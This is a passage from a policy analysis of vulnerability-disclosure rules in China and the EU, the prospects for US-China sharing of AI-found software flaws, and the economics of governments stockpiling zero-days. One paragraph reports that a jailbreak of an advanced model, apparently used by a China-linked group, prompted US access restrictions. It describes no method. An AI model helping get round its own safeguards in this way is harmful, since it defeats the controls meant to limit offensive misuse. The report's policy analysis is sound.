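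Scott and colleagues say the rules also leave unclear how closely a researcher can be connected to a vendor without taking on the vendor's duties, whether a multinational with an office in China counts as a vendor there, and how serious a flaw must be before anyone has to report it. They suspect some of this vagueness is deliberate, because it lets officials enforce the rules when it suits them.

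The exemption matters most when the affected vendor is not subject to China's reporting rules. Suppose an independent researcher in Shanghai finds a flaw in a program that a small foreign foundation maintains. The researcher can tell the foundation without telling the Chinese government, and the foundation has no business in China that would require it to report the flaw.

### Alibaba and Log4j

The best-known test of the rules came within three months. Log4j is a free tool, maintained by the Apache Software Foundation, that programs use to record their activity. Chen Zhaojun, a researcher on Alibaba Cloud's security team, found a flaw in it that attackers could exploit with something as simple as a chat message on a Minecraft server. By some estimates, a tenth of digital systems were vulnerable.

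Chen emailed Apache privately on 24 November 2021. By 9 December he had written again to warn that people were discussing the flaw in security forums. Later that month, MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, apparently because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

Alibaba had done well by the usual standards of coordinated disclosure. Scott and colleagues point out that Chen told the people who could repair the flaw and kept them informed. Article 7 also requires a vendor to notify the maker of a flawed component immediately, so Alibaba had complied with that part of the rules.

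Neither side made public the facts needed to tell whether Alibaba Cloud broke another part of the rules. If its own products used Log4j, which seems likely given how common it was, the company probably owed MIIT a report by about 26 November. If they didn't, the rules only encouraged a report. MIIT may not have relied on the rules when it suspended the partnership. Scott and colleagues cite an anonymous source who thought the ministry more likely relied on a clause in Alibaba's partnership contract, and reporting in *The Wall Street Journal* suggested the same. Other outlets described the suspension as enforcement of the 2021 rules.

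The ministry's complaint is easier to understand from its position. For about two weeks, Alibaba, a Chinese company, knew of a severe flaw in software running all over the country, and the ministry responsible for network security did not. Even before Apache finished a patch, officials could have looked for vulnerable systems and perhaps limited access to the most important ones. But each additional person who knows about an unpatched flaw could leak it, and Alibaba could not have controlled what happened to its report after the ministry passed it on.

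The penalty was mild, but it gave other companies a reason to report more than the rules require. A security team that finds a flaw in foreign code can avoid a penalty like Alibaba's by reporting every such flaw to MIIT. The claim that everyone must report is therefore closer to how a cautious Chinese company might behave than to what the law requires.

Scott and colleagues tested whether Chinese researchers responded by reporting less to foreign vendors, as some people expected. They used records of who received credit for flaws in products from Apple, Microsoft, VMware, F5 and Red Hat. They looked for changes after July 2020, when a draft law first raised the prospect of compulsory reporting, and after the rules were published and took effect in 2021. They found some effects, but these were smaller and less consistent than they had expected. Several comparisons, including those for VMware's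 products and for Apple's products as a whole, showed no clear effect. The data were noisy and covered at most a year under the rules, so the study could have missed a slow decline.

### Limits on publishing and on telling foreigners

Independent researchers escape the duty to report, but they face tight limits on whom else they may tell. Article 4 forbids anyone to "illegally collect, sell, or publish" information about flaws. The word "illegally" is important here. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* leaves it out of its summary, which makes the article look like a ban on collecting flaws at all. Article 9 sets out what researchers may and may not do:

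- They may not publish a flaw before the vendor has provided a fix. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must discuss it with the vendor and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which decide.
- They may not publish details of flaws in the networks and equipment that a particular operator is using.
- They may not exaggerate a flaw's danger or use it for fraud or extortion.
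- They may not publish or supply tools made for exploiting flaws to endanger network security.
- When they publish a flaw, they must publish a fix or protective advice with it.
- During major national events, they need the police ministry's consent to publish.
- They may not give undisclosed details to any organisation or person abroad other than the vendor.

Under Article 9, a researcher who wants to publish a flaw before the vendor has fixed it must wait for the Chinese authorities to assess it. Once the vendor has released a patch, the researcher can normally publish without asking anyone. The Strategist overstates the rule when it reads Article 9 as forbidding publication until the authorities have assessed a flaw.

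Most of this resembles good practice elsewhere. The large exception is that a Chinese researcher needs the ministries' agreement to publish a flaw before it is patched. Google's researchers normally give a vendor 90 days and then publish even if there is no patch, which puts pressure on slow vendors. When a vendor stalls, as the PHP Foundation did for two years, a Chinese researcher has to persuade officials to act or keep waiting.

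The last item on the list is the main limit on what Chinese organisations can share with the United States. A Chinese researcher may tell Microsoft about an unpatched flaw in Windows, but may not tell the American government, a foreign security firm, or an independent coordinator that passes reports to vendors. If a Chinese AI company used its model to find 5,000 flaws in open-source software, it could report them to each project, but could not lawfully give the whole list to the US clearinghouse Gold Eagle or to Anthropic so that they could compare it with their own findings and avoid duplicate work.

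These rules appear to leave two kinds of sharing open. First, Article 9 is about people and organisations that find and collect flaws, and does not seem aimed at stopping the Chinese government from passing information to another government. Second, the ban covers details of particular flaws, so a benchmark score showing how well a model hacks would not fall under it unless the accompanying report revealed an undisclosed flaw. Other Chinese secrecy laws might still apply to the score.

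If an American company with a Chinese business counts as a vendor under Article 2, it has to tell MIIT about flaws in its products within two days, including any that an American AI model found. The rules may therefore bring information about foreign companies' unpatched flaws into China while preventing private researchers from sending such information abroad to anyone but the vendor.

### The case for telling the state early

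In a July 2021 question-and-answer article, MIIT's cybersecurity bureau said the rules were mainly meant to protect national cybersecurity and keep network products and important systems running safely. The bureau also wanted vendors, network operators and the people who find, collect or publish flaws to have clear responsibilities. A trade newspaper printed the article on the same page as 工业和信息化部's *构建以新型数据中心为核心的智能算力生态体系* (2021), a piece about data centres.

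The bureau justified the two-day deadline by arguing that news of a flaw can spread quickly through websites, the press and conferences and put many users at risk, so the authorities need to act before the danger grows. It added that the Cybersecurity Law already required vendors to fix flaws immediately, tell users and report to the authorities. On this view, the 2021 rules mainly added a specific deadline to an existing duty.

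The argument for reporting to the state first is strongest for flaws that affect many organisations at once. A vendor knows its product but may not know which power stations or hospitals use it. A ministry that knows about the flaw can warn a whole industry, tell operators how to protect themselves and check that they have done so.

The bureau also wanted more control over publication. It said some platforms that collected flaws from researchers had been badly run and had published flaws without permission. Article 10 therefore requires these platforms to register with MIIT. Premature publication is dangerous because criminals learn about a flaw at the same time as the people who have to patch it, as the broken PHP embargo showed.

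China also has reason to want early warning because it depends heavily on foreign software. The NSA kept the EternalBlue flaw secret for years while Windows was widely used in China, so Chinese officials have little reason to rely on Washington for a warning. Reports from vendors and domestic researchers give Beijing another chance to learn about such flaws.

ASPI's commentary in The Strategist is critical of the rules overall but takes this defensive purpose seriously. It explains that Chinese leaders regard flaws as strategic resources that foreign adversaries can use against China. In 2019 the MSS said just one of the nearly 100 advanced hacking groups targeting the country had launched almost 4,000 attacks. The Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 accused a group linked to the CIA of attacking Chinese agencies and important industries from 2008 to 2019. These are claims by interested parties,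 but they help explain why officials wanted such a system. The Strategist also says the government could use the time between a report and a patch for spying.

China's defences did need attention. The Strategist cites a 2015 survey in which Qihoo 360 found flaws in 43.9% of more than two million websites. Owners fixed only 4.7% of those flaws after the firm notified them. These results can support the government's case for getting involved, but they also suggest that the weak point was getting owners to install fixes.

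The same problem appeared in 2026. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026) summarises an essay by the journalist Chang Che, who used scans by the firm Censys to compare countries' responses to the PHP2Shell flaw. A week after the flaw became public, the United States had patched more than a quarter of its potentially vulnerable services and China only 4%. Che concludes that China has become good at finding and accumulating flaws but is much worse at fixing them on a large scale. A single case cannot establish that, and Chinese websites may differ in ways that make patching slower. But if only 4% of services get a public patch in the first week, telling a ministry a few days earlier will not help most of them much.

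Another objection, which Katie Moussouris raised with The Record in 2021, is that governments would create a "treasure trove" for adversaries to steal if they gathered reports of unpatched flaws in one place. The theft of the NSA's tools supports this concern. MIIT may also hold reports of flaws in many vendors' products, and its collection will grow as AI finds more flaws.

### Zhou Hongyi and self-reliance

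The argument about dependence now extends to the AI models that find flaws. In a June 2026 speech, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, presented his company's Tulongfeng system as China's answer to Anthropic's Mythos. He argued that China has been shut out of the best American tools and so has to build its own.

There is good evidence that the exclusion puts Chinese firms at a disadvantage. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, compared disclosures by the American firms that had early access to Mythos with those by Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. Vendors took no longer than before to fix the flaws, so more disclosures meant more repairs. Mosk also cites a US government test of exploit-writing in which Mythos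 scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models at the time, scored 21.4.

Zhou has a product to sell, and showing that Tulongfeng matches Mythos would require testing Tulongfeng itself. But his broader point doesn't depend on the two being equal. If Chinese companies can't use the best foreign model to search their own code for flaws, they need a domestic one, even if it is worse.

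If Tulongfeng succeeds, the 2021 rules will determine where some of its findings go. 360 would have to report flaws in its own products to MIIT. It could choose whether to tell the ministry about flaws in foreign software that its products don't use, but it couldn't give the details to anyone abroad except the vendor. Self-reliance would therefore give China more findings of its own to discuss with other countries, but it wouldn't make it easier for the companies behind those findings to discuss them abroad.

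### How the European duty differs

The European Union has joined China in requiring vendors to tell the authorities about unpatched flaws. The European Union (2024) adopted the Cyber Resilience Act partly because many digital products had flaws and vendors provided updates inconsistently. Under the adopted text, the reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026 and most other requirements from 11 December 2027.

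Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw in their product once they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it, and to report severe security incidents that affect the product.

| | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that vendors must report | Any flaw in their product | Flaws that attackers are actively exploiting |
| Deadline | Two days | Early warning in 24 hours, more detail in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available |
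| Who receives the report | MIIT, which passes it to two other national bodies | A national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
| Sharing across borders | Researchers may not give undisclosed details to foreigners other than the vendor | The national team normally informs its counterparts in other member states where the product is available, but may delay this on security grounds |
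| Publication by researchers | Generally only after a fix | No comparable restriction |

The European deadline is shorter, but it applies to far fewer flaws. In Garrigues's reading of the Chinese rules, a vendor's deadline runs from when it detects a flaw, even if nobody has exploited it. A European vendor that finds such an unexploited flaw in its own code can patch it without telling any government. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only 1.4% of vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, so the Chinese rules could require many times more reports.

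The difference also affects how useful the reports would be to an intelligence service. A flaw that attackers are already using is a poor one to stockpile in secret, because at least one other group has it and the vendor is working on a patch, though an agency could still exploit it for a few days or weeks. The Chinese system also collects flaws that attackers may not have found, which are much more valuable. Moussouris had warned that the biggest danger was other countries copying China's requirement. The EU has copied early warning but doesn't require it for most of the flaws that worried her.

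### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Mosk reported in November 2026 that the Chinese government had not amended the 2021 rules, and a legal guide by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still lists them as part of Chinese cybersecurity law.

Mosk also checked whether officials had quietly become stricter after Anthropic launched Mythos in April 2026. Stricter enforcement would probably have led Chinese companies to publish fewer flaws, with a larger share coming out through independent organisations that issue CVE numbers. Instead, Chinese companies published more of their own flaws, and the independent share did not change. Between October 2025 and September 2026, 94% of the 2,099 published flaws in Chinese firms' products had a CVE number, which put them in the same international system as American flaws.

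This is good evidence against a broad clampdown on publication. It is weaker evidence on whether the government is holding flaws back. If AI helped Chinese companies find more flaws, they could publish as many as before while the number kept secret grew.

China's legislature amended the parent law, the Cybersecurity Law, on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. It was the first amendment since the law's adoption in 2016. *中国サイバーセキュリティ法の改正について* (2025), by the Japanese trade-security organisation CISTEC, reports that the amendment increased penalties, including for conduct that endangers the security of network products, and extended the law's reach outside China. The amendment also added support for AI research and for using AI in cyber defence. The 2021 rules take their penalties from the Cybersecurity Law, so a vendor that fails to report a flaw may now face a fine above the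 2021 maximum of 500,000 yuan.

At a press conference on 26 August 2026, MIIT vice-minister Xin Guobin promised to develop a database of flaws in AI products, and promised more monitoring and sharing of information about AI security risks, according to *工信部：建好用好人工智能产品安全漏洞库* (卢 and 代, 2026). The database is for flaws in AI products themselves, not flaws that AI finds in other software.

On 10 November, MIIT's vulnerability platform and a first group of 18 collection platforms published a self-discipline pact, according to 钛媒体's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026). The pact covers how the platforms register, manage their users, and collect, assess, handle and publish flaws. The platforms receive reports from independent researchers, who have no legal duty to report to MIIT, so the pact could give the ministry more influence over those findings without any change to the 2021 rules.

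## The argument that rivals with hacking programmes will not share

Neither the Vulnerabilities Equities Process nor China's 2021 rules would clearly stop one government from telling the other about a flaw. The pessimistic view is that neither government would want to, because each hacks the other and both rely on much of the same software.

### What a report would cost the sender

An agency that reveals a flaw to a rival usually loses the exploit it built to use that flaw. The rival can patch its own machines, block the traffic the exploit needs or tell the vendor. It can also search its old network records for traces of the exploit to find out which of its ministries the agency has already broken into. The exploit keeps working for longer if the rival is slow to patch, as China was with PHP.

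A company that searches code only to get flaws fixed does not lose an exploit by reporting them. But it would still worry, as an agency would, that a rival told about a flaw before it is patched can use the information to attack. The details that help a defender find the faulty code also help an attacker, and hospitals and banks in the sender's own country may be running the same code.

Leaving out the details may not help much, because AI can use a hint to find the flaw. On 16 October 2026, one of the original PHP researchers told Chainguard, the software distributor that later broke the embargo, that something was coming in PHP. According to Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, whose account Barnes relays, the company found the same issue that night using its own tooling and a frontier AI model with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. An intelligence service could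 try the same thing after a warning that named only the product.

### What silence gives away

If the two governments agreed to exchange every serious flaw their AI models found, a year of American reports would show Chinese analysts which programs the Americans search, which programs never come up, and which types of flaw the American models are good at finding.

Suppose the analysts initially see a 10% chance that an American agency is keeping a flaw in a certain mail server, and assume that an agency doing so would report nothing about that software. If the agency is keeping no flaw, they expect a search to produce at least one report 95% of the time. If no report comes, the chance that the agency is keeping a flaw rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or about 69%. The numbers are invented, but a fairly weak suspicion can become a strong one in this way without the Americans revealing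 anything. The analysts could then search the mail server with their own model, or watch its traffic more closely.

The Americans could protect themselves by leaving out some programs at random. If they said nothing about 30% of the programs in which they were keeping no flaw, silence about a program would raise the estimated chance that they were keeping a flaw in it only to about 27%. But the exchange would then have large gaps that helped nobody's defence, and the Chinese side might reasonably suspect that the gaps hid flaws the Americans were keeping.

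AI makes this kind of inference easier, because a government with a good model can search the same code and estimate what the other side should have found. This probably favours the United States for now. Mosk cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which two leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

### Nobody can check that the list is complete

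Anthropic can later use its published hashes to prove that it knew about a particular flaw on a particular date, but no similar method lets a government prove that it isn't keeping other flaws secret. To check that, inspectors would need to see the government's search records and stock of exploits, which it most wants to hide.

Inspecting the AI models raises similar problems. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese AI firms. Beijing would probably refuse any deep inspection of model weights and code, but promises without inspection would be hard to verify. Some Chinese analysts also worry that a later American administration could use whatever China had agreed to as evidence that it was not complying. Americans also have reasons for distrust. *Before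 parity*, a China Books Review essay in favour of limited cooperation, says China's espionage and its planting of cyberweapons in advance set a high barrier to it.

If neither side can check what the other is withholding, each has an incentive to hand over only the flaws it has no use for. The other side will expect this and has less reason to send anything better in return. Sharing these flaws would still have some value, since one that is useless to the NSA might let criminals into a Chinese hospital. But neither government would learn much about what the other was holding.

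### One flaw and three ways to report it

The order in which people learn of a flaw matters a great deal. Suppose an American agency's AI model finds a flaw in an open-source library that servers in both countries use to unpack compressed files. The agency has a working exploit, and the maintainers need 30 days to write and test a patch.

| Whom the agency tells | Before the patch | Once the patch is out |
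|---|---|---|
| The maintainers only | Users in both countries are at risk from anyone else who finds the flaw. The agency can still use its exploit. | Users in both countries can install the same patch. The agency loses access as they do. |
| The maintainers and China together | China can protect its most important systems, and has 30 days to attack others. | Everyone can install the patch, but Chinese hackers may already be inside some networks. |
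| China first, the maintainers ten days later | China has 40 days, and for the first ten nobody is working on a public fix. | The same as above, with ten more days of possible break-ins. |

If the agency tells only the maintainers, defenders in both countries gain when the patch appears, and the agency loses the most. If it tells China at the same time, both Chinese defenders and Chinese hackers gain a month. The agency might get some goodwill, but American users bear the risk. Telling China first is worse for almost everyone except China. Because the library is open source, Chinese engineers could write a private fix for their government's servers while its hackers used the flaw abroad.

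Once the patch is out, a separate message to Beijing adds little, because Chinese administrators can download the patch like anyone else. China Books Review makes the same point about Mythos, arguing that China will benefit as vendors patch software used worldwide. A message could still help administrators decide which patch to install first in a month when Microsoft fixes hundreds of flaws, but a public warning would do that too.

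So a government channel for sharing individual flaws would be dangerous before a patch is released and mostly redundant afterwards. The main exception is a flaw that no vendor will fix. If the flaw is in a Chinese company's product, telling the vendor amounts to telling the state, because the vendor must report it to MIIT within two days.

Maintainers can also unintentionally alert the Chinese government to a flaw. They often share a patch early with companies that build their code into other products. If one of those companies is a Chinese vendor and the flaw affects its product, the 2021 rules appear to require it to tell MIIT before the flaw is public.

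### How word of the PHP flaws got out

The PHP flaws show how hard it is for many people to keep a secret, even when all of them are supposed to be defenders. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif told the PHP Foundation about the flaws on 11 August. Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's board, said close to 100 vendors were eventually working under the embargo.

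The flaws stayed secret for most of ten weeks, then leaked in several ways at once. Rumours reached social media about two days before the patch. On 20 October, a user of the Hacker News forum posted the flaws' CVE numbers and said they affected versions going back to PHP 5, as Poireault (2026) describes in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, but Chainguard published fixed builds more than six hours before it, which let attackers study the fix while most users were waiting for it.

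The leaks seem to have done limited damage. The foundation knew of no working attack code in circulation when it released the patches. Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly after the release, and Whittaker reports that defenders largely averted a wave of website hacks. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt on 17 October. That was before the public rumours, so the attackers may have heard about the flaws privately or found them themselves.

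Large embargoes are fragile. If each of 100 organisations has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding one more organisation raises this by less than half a percentage point. So with a circle as large as PHP's, the main danger in adding a rival government would be that it could secretly use the flaw itself, rather than leak it, and the other members might never find out.

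### Who can use Mythos

Access to Anthropic's strongest models is the clearest recent evidence of who shares with whom. Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, seven months before it launched Project Glasswing. When it expanded the programme in June 2026, the new members included the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*.

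At a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and they refused. Telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays a New York Times report that the White House was alarmed and that US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

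In June the US government cut off its allies too, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for any foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic withdrew the models, as The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reports. Anthropic believed officials had acted after learning of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

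Two weeks later the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the policy changes partly to anxiety about China and partly to distrust of the partnerships the technology requires.

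The pattern fits the pessimistic view, but it concerns access to a method for finding flaws, which is much more sensitive than a single flaw. When Microsoft uses Mythos to find and patch a flaw in Windows, Chinese users get the patch. Anthropic also set its own restrictions before the government stepped in, so they are weaker evidence of what officials would have chosen.

China also has reasons for suspicion. The Next Web, citing TechTimes, reports that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, and that the agency could use the model against networks in China and Iran. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials privately fear the model could become an offensive weapon. They would find it hard to see an offer of help from Anthropic as purely defensive.

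### What exclusion cost Chinese firms

Mosk's November 2026 study gives the best estimate of what Chinese firms missed. It compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners, Anthropic and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. For each firm, Mosk counted the flaws in its products that became public each month, from six months before the April launch to six months after.

The method, difference-in-differences, takes the change at the Glasswing firms and subtracts the change at the Chinese firms over the same period. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in interest in security. In the main equation,

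log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access,

N is the number of flaws published for a firm in a month, and access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has Mythos and 0 otherwise. Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, published flaws rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per Glasswing firm per month. High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their previous level. As a check, Mosk reran the estimate with the launch dated a year earlier and found no effect.

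The size of the effect is less certain. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm had 29 flaws a month and the average Chinese firm had 0.6, so the two groups are very different. When Mosk limits the Chinese group to 27 named technology firms, the increase falls to about 90%. The increase is about 40% when the comparison is with 26 large firms outside China that did not yet have access, but that result covers only the first two months after the launch and is weakly significant.

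Mythos may not explain the whole increase either. Flaws credited to the Glasswing firms' own teams rose from about four to 32 per firm per month, but that accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos, roughly tripled.

Exclusion probably leaves more undiscovered flaws in Chinese firms' products. The study does not show that exclusion led to more break-ins. The Glasswing firms had about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months of publication, about the same before and after the launch. Mosk cautions that the data are too imprecise to rule out a moderate change, and that attackers probably developed many of the exploits they used in 2026 before Mythos arrived.

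Chinese firms did get some indirect help. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and more in other companies' code. Some of those companies were Chinese, although few researchers worked on their code.

The exclusion may also harm Americans. According to Mosk, the flaws that attackers exploit in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which they use in large networks of infected devices. Attackers can use those networks against targets in any country, so Americans benefit when a Chinese router maker finds a flaw before attackers do.

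China Books Review proposes a compromise in which Anthropic's engineers would use Mythos, under a cap on usage, to test the code of a few systemically important Chinese firms in exchange for Chinese restraint. The firms would get some of the benefit without access to the model. But they would have to show their code to an American company whose staff reportedly help the NSA, and some Chinese experts are already wary of joint testing of AI models. Washington would also have to trust a promise of restraint that it could not easily check.

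### When a flaw threatens both sides

Optimists reply that governments do share information about dangers they have in common. Geopolitechs describes American experts who argue that a catastrophe caused by AI in the United States would quickly spread to China, so both countries would gain from sharing warnings. It also points out that the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules for reporting nuclear accidents. One weakness of this comparison is that a state does not give up a weapon by reporting a reactor accident.

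The PHP case offers some support for the optimists. Before the patches were out, the EU's computer emergency team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publicly told organisations to prepare to install them. The EU team also suggested isolating internet-facing systems that organisations could not patch immediately. Chinese defenders could read this advice as easily as European ones. But both agencies issued it after the leak, when keeping quiet would have protected very little. Similarly, the NSA had reported EternalBlue to Microsoft only after thieves had taken its tools.

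Criminals give the two governments a better reason to cooperate. According to The Next Web, Google confirmed in May 2026 the first known case of an attacker using AI to discover a zero-day and build an exploit that the attacker then used. The attacker was a criminal. Once criminals are using a flaw, a spy agency has less to gain from keeping it secret, and both countries have victims to protect. American officials put threats from non-state actors on the agenda for the 2026 talks with China.

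Competitors can cooperate against outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, but they share information about attempts to copy their models' abilities by training cheaper models on those models' answers. However, the outsiders they worry about are largely Chinese laboratories, so this is also sharing within one side.

The optimists' reply works best for flaws that criminals already have, or that are too destructive to be useful for spying. In those cases the vendor's patch and a public warning provide most of the protection, so a private channel between governments would add little. The reply is much weaker for a flaw that lets a spy read files without being noticed. Because PHP runs on so many servers in both countries, a serious flaw in it threatens both, but an exploit for it is also valuable to both. An agency that holds such an exploit will want to keep it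 for as long as it expects nobody else to find the flaw.

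## The argument that AI makes secret flaws less worth keeping

AI may be taking away one reason for an agency to keep a flaw secret, which is that nobody else will find it. In September 2026, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argued that the oncoming flood of AI-found flaws "demands changes" to how the United States keeps some of them for hacking operations. Healey is the Columbia researcher who estimated the size of the NSA's stock of flaws, and Daniel is the former White House coordinator who explained the process to the public in 2014.

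In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) had already compared the flood he expects to the early 2000s, when programs such as SQL Slammer spread across the internet in minutes because nearly all computers had the same flaws. He reports that Daniel sees the danger as "our legacy technical debt" coming due. Rob Joyce, who defended secrecy in 2017, likens it to a forest fire that clears out old software. Many of the flaws that agencies keep secret are presumably in that old software.

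Workload alone would strain the VEP. Its board normally meets monthly, and the government disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP in fiscal 2023. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, from Unit 42, a research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reports that the team's AI system found 14,090 flaws in two months. If American agencies found 1% as many, the board would have about 70 new cases a month. More meetings could ease the workload, but AI may also change whether the government should disclose each flaw or keep it secret.

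### A rule for when to disclose

The basic reasoning fits on one line. A government should disclose a flaw when

p × H > V,

where p is the chance that a rival or a criminal finds the flaw while the government is keeping it, H is the harm the finder could do to the government's own country, and V is what the government gains by keeping the flaw over the same period.

Military budgets give a rough idea of V. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that the Marine Corps would need to spend $125 million to $375 million over five years to maintain at least five working cyber weapons. That is $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. These figures measure cost rather than benefit, and an exploit that revealed a planned attack could be worth far more. Still, $10 million a year is a reasonable value to try for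 V.

| Chance per year that a hostile party finds the flaw | Expected harm if H is $30 million | Expected harm if H is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | $1.7 million | $57 million |
| 20% | $6 million | $200 million |
| 50% | $15 million | $500 million |

The $30 million flaw might be in a specialised product that few American companies use. The government should keep it secret at the two lower rates and disclose it at 50%. The $1 billion flaw might be in Windows, and the government should disclose it at any of these rates. So AI would mainly change decisions about moderately dangerous flaws. This test would have favoured disclosing EternalBlue long before AI, unless the NSA valued it at much more than $10 million a year or thought rivals had almost no chance of finding it.

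Rediscovery also lowers V, because whoever finds the flaw may tell the vendor. Suppose an exploit is worth $10 million for each year it survives. If the agency has a 5.7% chance of losing it each year, the exploit is worth about $27 million over three years. If the chance is 50%, it is worth about $9 million.

### What researchers measured in 2017

Before AI could find many flaws, two studies tried to measure how often a second party finds the same one.

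Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied 207 exploits developed between 2002 and 2016 by a private research group, which they called BUSBY to protect its identity. The group had supplied exploits to nation-state actors (Dark Reading, *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*), so its flaws were probably similar to those that agencies keep. The researchers checked which flaws later became public. The risk of independent discovery was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% in the first 90 days (Clary, 2017, *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*). Over the whole period, 40% of the flaws became public.

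Clary thought these results weakened the case for reform. If rivals rarely find the same flaws, a board acting in good faith might vote to keep most of them.

The sample was small, though, and it came from a supplier with an interest in the answer. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average shelf life was closer to one year than to RAND's 6.9 years. RAND's survival figures also suggest that an agency would lose exploits faster than 5.7% a year. According to Infowarrior's *Rand*, which reproduces the study's key findings, a quarter of the exploits did not survive 18 months. At 5.7% a year, outside discovery would account for only about a third of those losses. Vendors may have removed many of the other flaws by accident while changing their code.

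The other study, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), found a higher rediscovery rate. It examined reports of serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two independent parties had reported it. The July version put the rate at 15% to 20%.

CyberSecPolitics' *Did not ever look at the data* (2017) objected within days that the numbers could not be right. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. They had relied on Chrome's "duplicate" labels, but Google's testing software had generated many of the duplicates, and in other cases the same person had reported a flaw twice. They checked the records by hand and published a revision in October.

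The revised rediscovery rate was 12.7%, or 340 of 2,679 flaws. It was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure is almost certainly too low, because two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other but OpenSSL's records credit only one. In the revision, Herr and colleagues also dropped their earlier suggestion that rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping secret might explain up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

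Much of the gap between 5.7% and 12.7% comes from what each team could observe. BUSBY's members developed exploits for their own use or for sale, while Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people search in the hope of a reward. Bounty hunters tend to find the same, easier flaws. RAND also counted a flaw only once it had become public, while Herr and colleagues also counted flaws reported privately to the vendor a second time.

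The periods differ too. Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only between the first report and the patch, since people have little reason to report a flaw that everyone knows about. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries they counted came within a month of the first report, so their 12.7% is not really a yearly rate. Other searchers have much longer to find a flaw that an agency keeps for five years than one that a vendor patches in five weeks.

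Neither study measured how often an American and a Chinese agency secretly find the same flaw. Clary notes that RAND's figure might overstate this overlap, because the two countries' agencies may search different software for different targets. Somebody else had found one of five zero-days in the Shadow Brokers leak, which suggests a rate of 20%. Herr and colleagues warn against relying on that sample because its relation to the NSA's full stock is unknown.

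### A stock of 50 flaws

Small differences in the yearly rediscovery rate matter a great deal to an agency that keeps flaws for years. If the agency starts with 50 flaws and each has the same chance r of being rediscovered each year, the number still secret after three years is 50 × (1 − r)³.

| Yearly rate | Where the rate comes from | Still secret after three years | New flaws needed each year to keep 50 |
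|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND | 42 | 3 |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues' revision, treated as a yearly rate | 33 | 6 |
| 20% | The top of their original range | 26 | 10 |
| 50% | An assumption about AI | 6 | 25 |

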